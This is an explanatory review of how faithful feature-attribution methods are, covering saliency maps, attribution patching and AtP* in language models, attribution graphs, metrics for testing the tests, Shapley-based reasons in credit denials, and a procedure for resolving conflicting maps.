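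When a model is built by hand, there is no doubt about how it works. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known, including models with interactions, cancellation and sudden jumps in the output. A wrong score is then the method's error, provided that the test defines in advance what the score should measure. But hand-built models are much simpler than trained ones, so good results on them may not carry over.

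PatternLocal clearly beat Integrated Gradients on XOR, but on the brain scans, with all scores included, Integrated Gradients had the lowest errors and PatternLocal had nearly the highest. The images, network and type of feature all differed between the two benchmarks, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. A ranking from one artificial task is therefore weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about a hospital's own network. Some failures do generalise. If a method gives credit to pixels that cannot affect the output, its highlights on an ordinary network need independent confirmation.

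## How well do gradient attributions work inside language models?

Researchers can also score a language model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, such as the output of one neuron. These scores are easier to check than pixel scores, because a researcher can change one activation, run the rest of the model and see how its output changes.

The usual check uses two prompts that differ in one detail. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses prompts in which Mary and John go to a store, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". In the altered prompt, a third name replaces the second "John", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The model's score is the pre-softmax value of "Mary" minus that of "John".

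Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one activation a with its value a′ from the altered prompt. If f(a) is the model score as a function of that activation, the effect of the swap is f(a′) − f(a). This is occlusion with a′ as the baseline. The model computes a′ on an ordinary prompt, so the swap is less artificial than setting the activation to zero.

Each swap requires its own run, and there can be billions of activations to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore proposed estimating the effects from the gradient, using the linear term of the Taylor expansion:

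f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

This estimate is Gradient×Input measured from a baseline, apart from the sign. Running the model once on each prompt gives every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for all the attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to find components to test with real swaps. For this purpose, an overestimate does little harm because one more run exposes it, but an underestimate is worse because nobody may ever test the component.

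The estimates can be rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them with real swaps and reports an R² of 0.27, with estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. For the most extreme estimate, the model score rose steeply and then levelled off as the activation moved towards a′, so the tangent overshot. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for the whole residual stream, the running total of what the layers have added at one position.

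### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position, and a softmax turns the results into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is the sigmoid σ(s), where s is how well the key matches the query relative to the others.

Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the altered one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient at s = 6 is almost zero:

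| Calculation | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the original prompt | −0.02 |
| Average of five gradients between the two prompts | −0.78 |
| Actual change | −0.88 |

The single gradient underestimates the change by a factor of about 45. Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates for queries and keys in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly after each swap and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than running the model two more times.

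Gradient estimates can also miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a swap raises the model score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, the estimated total is about 0.01, and the component drops out of the ranking.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, giving L estimates for a model with L layers. They add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1. In a model with 21 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 19 gives 0.01. The combined score is 0.51, only half the true effect but large enough to notice.

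AtP* combines the two repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than all the alternatives, including swapping random subsets or blocks of activations, and AtP* needed fewer still. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights.

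Blocking layers improved the estimates for a few badly underestimated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation, but a third had no direct effect. This repair needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair, only the attention repair for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

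The AtP* paper evaluated how well the method ranks components, not how accurately it estimates their effects. AtP* also did notably worse when activations from the original prompt were put into the altered one, and the paper could not explain why. To check for missed components, the paper swaps random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

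### Do normalization layers cause the errors?

Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, and the division makes this step nonlinear. Nanda suggested holding the denominator fixed when computing gradients. Kramár and colleagues analysed a simplified layer that divides a vector by its length. If the original activation is (1, 0), the suggestion helps with one of these swaps and hurts with the other:

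| New activation | True output | Tangent estimate | Estimate with a fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) |

Fixing the denominator generally helps when the swap turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, which is more likely for a whole residual stream than for one neuron.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the role of normalization by replacing the varying denominators in GPT-2 models with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning the models to recover most of their performance. A common estimate of what each attention head adds directly to the output, which had been off by 49 per cent of the average effect in GPT-2 Small, became exact. But attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate on sentences like the one about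 Mary and John. The accompanying post of the same title concludes that other nonlinearities, such as the attention softmax, must be the main source of error. That seems right for small components in GPT-2 Small, though the test doesn't cover swaps of whole residual streams.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues bring Integrated Gradients into the network to deal with flat gradients. They blend the word embeddings z′ of the altered prompt with the embeddings z of the original, compute a gradient for each blend, and average:

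score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) · Σₖ [gradient at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)], for k = 1, …, m

They score connections between components, so *a* is the output of the sending component, and they take the gradient at the input of the receiving component. Five blends were enough in practice.

Blending the embeddings changes every activation at once, whereas a real swap changes one connection and leaves the rest of the prompt alone, so this method only approximates an average along the path of the swap. That may be why path averaging did not consistently reduce the error in the estimated effects. Its scores still had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on all six tasks tested, higher than the plain gradient's each time.

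The main test was whether the scores could identify a circuit, a small set of connections that carries out a task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections. Hanna and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on these internal connections, in which they kept the ones a method selected, gave all the others their values from the altered prompt, and measured how much of the original performance remained.

On subject-verb agreement, the plain gradient's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because they missed an essential connection from the word embeddings to the first layer. Path averaging found that connection. It also recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the performance than the plain gradient on naming a capital's country. On the sentences about Mary and John, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%, while circuits chosen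 from real swaps soon passed 80%.

A larger comparison from 2025 gives a less clear advantage. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, kept between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections and plotted the share of the model score that each circuit recovered. The error is the area between that curve and full recovery, so lower is better:

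| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real swaps | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Path-averaged gradient | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

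Mueller and colleagues conclude that path averaging performs best on average, but on this measure it beat the plain gradient in only four of the 11 combinations of model and task, tied in four and lost in three. Without the result for Qwen-2.5 on the names task, the plain gradient would have the lower average error. The area also gives little weight to small circuits, since those with up to 10 per cent of the connections cover only a tenth of the range. It could therefore miss gains at the sizes Hanna and colleagues cared about, roughly 1 to 2 per cent.

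Real swaps did badly on Qwen-2.5, although they measure directly what the gradients estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the swaps are slow. They also point out that swapping connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. If either of two connections is enough to produce the output, swapping one has no effect, just as deleting one feature has no effect on min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1). Choosing connections by their individual effects could therefore give the wrong circuit even if every effect were estimated perfectly.

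*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries to a later competition on the benchmark did well by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes path averaging as a standard remedy for flat gradients. The paper also notes that some researchers choose components by how much they change the model's output distribution and then judge the circuit by the same quantity, which favours their method.

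### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid the approximation by building a model in which the effects really are linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a network called a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the language model's feed-forward layers, using features of which only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, they then hold the attention weights and normalization denominators at the values they took on that prompt. The input to feature t is now an exact sum over the earlier features, word embeddings and error terms that feed into it:

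hₜ = Σₛ aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of source s and wₛₜ is the weight connecting it to t. The products aₛwₛₜ are the connections in the graph. The error terms add back what the transcoder failed to reproduce, so on this prompt the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original.

Scores that are exact for the rebuilt model may be wrong for the original, because the two may respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the original model. The graph's measure of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect, which is good evidence that the graphs capture much of what happens. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The researchers suspect that the fixed denominators partly explain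 why the effect sizes diverge so much.

A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about single steps but is less reliable for long chains. Graphs also fail to explain the model's behavior on some prompts. When a prompt disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the graph at those words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

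### Do attribution scores for learned features predict steering?

A sparse autoencoder learns features from a model's activations instead of replacing a layer. It rewrites an activation vector as

a = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + error

where uⱼ is the strength of feature j, usually zero, and dⱼ is a fixed direction. By the chain rule, the model score changes with uⱼ at the rate dⱼ · ∂f/∂a. The estimated effect of swapping one feature is therefore

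(uⱼ′ − uⱼ) · (dⱼ · ∂f/∂a)

Autoencoder features aren't always more useful than single neurons for locating a concept, though researchers hope they match human concepts better. In one of Mueller and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2 2B, changing the selected neurons produced the expected answer to science questions 82 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70 per cent for autoencoder features.

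*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests whether attribution scores for such features predict the effects of changing them. The researchers took features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small as it processed sentences from film reviews. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review is positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input to explain the probes' outputs.

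The researchers steered GPT-2 by strengthening each of 116 features in turn at the last token, and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the steering effects. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
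|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input (identical) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient×Input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The experiment's design accounts for much of the attribution methods' failure on direction. The scores explain the probe but are tested by steering GPT-2, so a score can describe the probe perfectly and still fail if GPT-2's later layers use the feature differently. Steering also tests how the output changes as a feature increases, whereas SHAP measures how much the feature's current value contributes relative to its average. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative SHAP score whenever its value is below average.

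Averaging makes this worse. The researchers averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences as the baseline. For the linear probe, the result is

weight × (average of the feature in the 2,000 sentences − its average in the 100)

Both sets are random draws from the same collection, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, and its sign is probably mostly due to chance. Multiplying an informative weight by a nearly random sign would remove information about direction, which would explain why the weights reached 0.41 and the scores −0.05. Chance differences also tend to be larger for features whose activity varies more. If those features tend to be strong when active, steering pushed them harder, which could explain part of the correlation with the size of the effect.

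The linear probe's three identical results count as one finding, and that finding is fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations stayed significant after correction, though samples of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem. Among features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe. These correlations are weak, but better than those for the averaged scores.

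The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. After they appended a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but it was barely better than chance after they deleted such a word (0.52). They take this to mean that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position could also explain the difference, because they read the features at the last token, and the appended word was always next to it, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

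### Attribution to input words

Attribution patching becomes a word attribution method when the patched activation is a token's embedding. As Hanna and colleagues point out, the formula is then essentially Gradient×Input with a baseline, and averaging the gradient over blends of the two prompts gives Integrated Gradients.

A baseline that works well for swaps can be misleading when used to score words. The two prompts about Mary and John differ only in the second "John", so z − z′ is zero for every other word. Both methods therefore give "Mary" a score of zero, although the model has to copy that word to answer correctly. The map identifies the word that accounts for the difference between the prompts, but can miss other words the answer depends on. With a baseline of zeros, the other words could also receive nonzero scores.

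Attribution graphs trace influence from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the "N" already given. Three main paths led to "DAG", one from each of the last three words. "National" had little influence in the graph, and they suspect it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

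The same limitation can hide the most important word. One prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the attention heads attended to that "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", the word that also ends the prompt. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

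Newer methods try to explain the attention itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention weights by interactions between features at the attending and attended positions, and add these interactions to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes ACC++, which looks for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. It uses a single run of the original model. For a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, such an explanation could give the first "Aunt" credit that a graph with fixed attention leaves out.

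## What should one conclude when maps or tests disagree?

When two saliency maps disagree, tests of which one is more faithful often disagree as well. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) measured the disagreement between tests using an approach from psychology, where researchers who have no true score to compare a test with can still check whether its results are consistent.

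They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps of all 10,000 test images with four methods: the gradient, Gradient×Input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP. They added an edge detector, which ignores the network. Then they scored every map in three ways:

- AOPC, deleting the top-ranked pixels first
- AOPC, deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first
- a "faithfulness" score, which is the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the drop when that pixel alone changes

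To see whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. For the faithfulness score without the edge detector, α was below 0.1.

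When α is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image. The test could still be right, because one method could be better for images of frogs and another for images of ships.

The tests also disagreed with each other. Across images, the correlation between the faithfulness score and AOPC with top-ranked pixels deleted first was 0.34 for gradient maps and 0.00 for SHAP maps. When deleted pixels were set to the average colour, Gradient×Input ranked best if the top-ranked pixels were deleted first, but worst if the lowest-ranked pixels were. The edge detector was among the best methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first. Maps that mark edges give low scores to plain areas, and replacing a plain area with the average colour removes little information. With random colours instead of the average colour, SHAP ranked best when the top-ranked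 pixels were deleted first.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one network and one dataset, so their results show only that such tests can be unreliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got more consistent results with a different kind of test. They arranged four photographs in a grid, two from the target class, and checked whether positive scores fell on those two and negative scores on the others. On ImageNet, α was between 0.49 and 0.85. But different measures still ranked the methods differently, and a map that highlights a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score.

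More recent work has found similar problems in other settings. For attributions that explain a model's uncertainty, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports near-zero correlations between measures meant to capture the same property. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that removal tests on language models can be unfair to some methods, because they remove different amounts of information depending on how a method spreads its scores. It proposes a correction for the expected information loss.

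### Testing the tests on known explanations

A test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) therefore proposes diagnosticity, the probability that a test scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring it requires pairs of explanations in which we already know which one is more faithful. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study compared faithful explanations with random ones, which is an easier task than choosing between two serious methods.

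Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which make predictions by checking one pixel after another. They treated the pixels a tree checked as the perfect explanation and expected every test to give it a perfect score. The images showed simple shapes on a black or textured background.

| Test | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
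|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They concluded that the tests are not reliable enough for real use. The worse results on textured backgrounds support the off-distribution objection, since blacking out part of the background changes a textured image but not one with a black background.

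However, the expected scores are questionable. AOPC is an average drop in the output, so it need not equal 1 for a perfect map. The researchers also weighted each pixel by how well it separated the training examples, not by how much it changed this particular output. Infidelity can therefore be high even though the tree checked those pixels. Part of what looks like measurement error here arises because the tests are designed for pixel weights with a different meaning.

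Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also describe an earlier paper, *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), which checked ten tests against a list of desirable properties. Pixel flipping did best, though not perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this approach requires researchers to agree on which properties are desirable, and that they don't agree.

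### Three kinds of claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between tests is not error. They rebuilt eight criteria from the three choices described earlier, and these fall into three groups.

| Group | What the explanation is taken to claim | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the model score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
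| Dependence | Disturbing the highlighted features changes the model score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The highlighted features keep the model score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

The two prediction gaps measure how far the prediction moves, in either direction, when noise is added to the top-ranked features for one gap or to the remaining features for the other.

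Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features for which three of these criteria each rank a different map first. The model score is 20 when all features are present, and deleting them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each map's top two features.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
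|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁ and x₂ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂ and x₃ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃ and x₄ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first map gives the exact effect of deleting each feature on its own, but x₁ and x₂ do almost nothing without the other two features. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ leaves a score of 1. Neither noise nor odd model behaviour can explain the disagreement, because all the calculations are exact and adding a feature never lowers the score.

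Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why tests of faithfulness differ. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, fill in one incomplete idea differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They favour the second reason, because a list of highlighted words could mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to produce it. Which claim to test depends only on how the explanation is meant to be used.

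The argument about highlighted words is convincing, but the eight reconstructions add less support than they seem to. Shanklin and colleagues admit only criteria for judging an explanation by the model's outputs, so all eight were bound to share that standard. Someone who wants a map of the model's internal computation has a different concept of faithfulness, not just a different way of specifying the same one. Measurement error also matters, since the correlation between two sets of AOPC scores was between 0.57 and 0.77 when Tomsett and colleagues changed only the replacement colour.

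### What should a credit-denial notice say?

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials in the United States to show how an explanation's intended use can settle these choices. A lender that rejects an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

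The setting helps determine which baseline to use. A notice explains why the lender denied credit instead of approving it, partly to show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's example methods also compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

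The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley shares are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4.

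Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but create another problem:

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley shares | late payments, inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest effects when corrected alone | credit history, credit use | 4 |
| Largest effect when corrected together | late payments and either credit history or credit use | 7 |

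The second rule lists two factors whose effects overlap, so correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. It also fails when either of two problems alone triggers a penalty, because correcting only one then changes nothing. The third rule is best for someone who can correct both entries, but it must omit one of two equally important factors.

Shanklin and colleagues don't choose a rule for interactions, and they leave justifying the other two choices, the assessment and the way of combining results, to future work. So even with a legal text and a stated purpose, two careful auditors could still prefer different notices. The use rules out some tests but may leave more than one.

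### Is agreement between maps evidence of faithfulness?

Some researchers judge a method by whether it agrees with other methods. Jukić and colleagues defend this as one source of evidence among several. They reason that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its features, so at least one of two disagreeing methods must be unfaithful. The linear model from the first section is a counterexample, because (3, 1) and (3, 4) rank the features differently and both are correct. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging by agreement assumes most methods are close to the truth, an assumption they cannot verify.

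Agreement means little when methods are closely related. In the experiments by Jukić and colleagues, DeepLIFT and the version of SHAP built on it had a correlation of 1.00 on the LSTM for all four datasets. Related methods can also mislead in the same way. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients both give x₂ no credit, although lowering x₂ below 1 would lower the score.

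*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) suggests that two methods that work in distinct ways but give similar results are probably about equally faithful or equally unfaithful. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that they are faithful. Agreement is most informative when the methods could easily have disagreed. For example, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give different scores for x₁x₂, so a close match between them is some evidence against a strong interaction of that kind.

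The choice of agreement measure also matters less than it may seem. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation because near-ties affect it less than they affect Kendall's τ, but the two measures also have different scales. For DistilBERT on sentences labelled subjective or objective, average agreement was 0.31 with Pearson's correlation and 0.18 with τ. If the scores were normally distributed, a Pearson's correlation of 0.31 would correspond to a τ of about 0.20, so the difference in scale could explain most of the gap.

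### Training a model so that its maps agree

Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree partly because a text model's internal representations of different words become too similar. They tried two training penalties. Tying keeps each word's final representation close to its original embedding, and conicity stops the representations from all pointing in the same direction.

Tying raised average agreement in every case. On DistilBERT, Pearson's correlation rose from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60. Conicity was less reliable and lowered agreement for some combinations of model and dataset. With either penalty, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by at most three points on the test data. The drop was small partly because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points on the validation data.

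Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained for agreement directly. Their loss has the form

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement between two maps

The maps are the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the disagreement term combines Pearson's correlation with rank correlation. The printed formula adds the correlations, but minimising the loss increases agreement only if they are subtracted. The experiments used small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features.

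On California house price data, pairwise rank agreement between the two maps rose from 87 to 96 per cent. It also rose from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was part of the loss. On electricity price data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A larger λ increased agreement further but also reduced accuracy further, though the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

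The researchers added random features to the data to check whether consensus training had made the maps uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME put random features in its top five 11.8 per cent of the time before consensus training and 9.1 per cent after. This is reassuring, but a method can give useless features low scores and still misjudge the relative importance of the useful ones.

Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, did this too but hardly improved agreement. The hand-worked model suggests why, since its gradient and Integrated Gradients maps differ even though it is perfectly linear. Consensus training may favour models whose largest slopes belong to the features that contribute most.

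Both approaches change the model. Tying, for instance, made DistilBERT less confident in its predictions. The retrained model's maps therefore can't show which of two conflicting maps was right about the original. They are relevant if a company deploys the retrained model, and a small loss of accuracy may be worth it for a model that is easier to describe.

### Averaging the maps

Averaging leaves the model alone. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, justify it with a calculation. If E₁, …, E_J are the maps, Ē is their average and Ê is the true map, then

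average of ‖Eⱼ − Ê‖² = ‖Ē − Ê‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The last term can't be negative, so the average map's error is never larger than the typical error of the individual maps. But the equation holds for any Ê, including a completely wrong map, so it can't show that the average map is faithful. It also doesn't guarantee that the average map has a smaller error than the best single map.

Rieger and Hansen assume that one true map exists and that all the methods estimate it equally well. Both assumptions can fail when methods measure different things. If we rescale (3, 1) and (3, 4) to sum to 1, as they do, and then average them, we get about (0.59, 0.41), which is neither the slopes nor the contributions.

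Averaging saliency maps from different methods did well on a test that removed whole segments from ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-101, the plain average scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. On ResNet-50, the average only tied with guided backpropagation, at 80.9. Guided backpropagation's maps are largely insensitive to a network's later layers, so a high score on this test is limited evidence of faithfulness.

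More elaborate averages involve similar choices. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses weights that improve certain quality measures, so the result depends on which measures are used. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the rankings from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP and penalises features whose signs conflict. These three methods are easier to compare because they all measure amounts, but on some networks they are the same calculation. Averaging makes most sense for repeated runs of one method, where the differences are noise.

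### Do the maps help anyone?

Some engineers would judge saliency maps by whether they help people find faults, fix them or predict what a model will do. A map describes only an input that someone already has, so an engineer might learn just as much by running the model on many test examples and looking for what the failures have in common. A fair trial would compare people who have maps with people who spend the same time studying examples and querying the model.

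The evidence so far is mixed on whether explanations help people find faults in models. The LIME explanation that highlighted "Posting" and "Host" exposed a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, but the 54 participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues failed to identify defective models from saliency maps. Usefulness is a good reason to adopt or drop a method, but it doesn't replace faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights shows that an unfaithful explanation can improve people's performance while misinforming them about the model. A trial should therefore count the faults that people correctly identify.

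### A procedure for conflicting maps

For a single prediction, the following steps resolve many conflicts or show that there was none:

1. **State the question.** "What would change the score if it rose slightly?" calls for slopes, while "What accounts for the difference from an average applicant?" calls for contributions. Write down what result would count against the map before looking at it.
2. **Fix the model score and the baseline.** Decide between a probability and a pre-softmax value, and choose a baseline that fits the question. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting these assumptions alongside any heatmap or ranking.
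3. **Check whether the model is close to linear.** Measure the gradient's error on changes of a realistic size, and if it is large, use the gradient only for smaller changes.
4. **Compare only methods that estimate the same quantity.** Run any method that samples more than once, and increase the number of samples or steps. If occlusion and Integrated Gradients still disagree with the same baseline, look for interactions.
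5. **Intervene on the top features.** Change them one at a time and in pairs, then do the same with some low-ranked and random features. The low-ranked ones matter because a map can miss a feature that has a substitute.

For the fifth step, Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, offer a useful standard. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for such altered inputs. Training hasn't prepared most existing models for blanked-out pixels or missing words, so a realistic substitute, such as another applicant's income or a different name in a sentence, is usually safer.

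In the credit example, testing all four factors singly and in pairs takes only ten altered applications. The results would reveal the interaction between credit history and credit use and show which two corrections lower the log-odds most. With thousands of pixels or words, trying every pair is impractical, so a map is still useful for choosing which features to test first.
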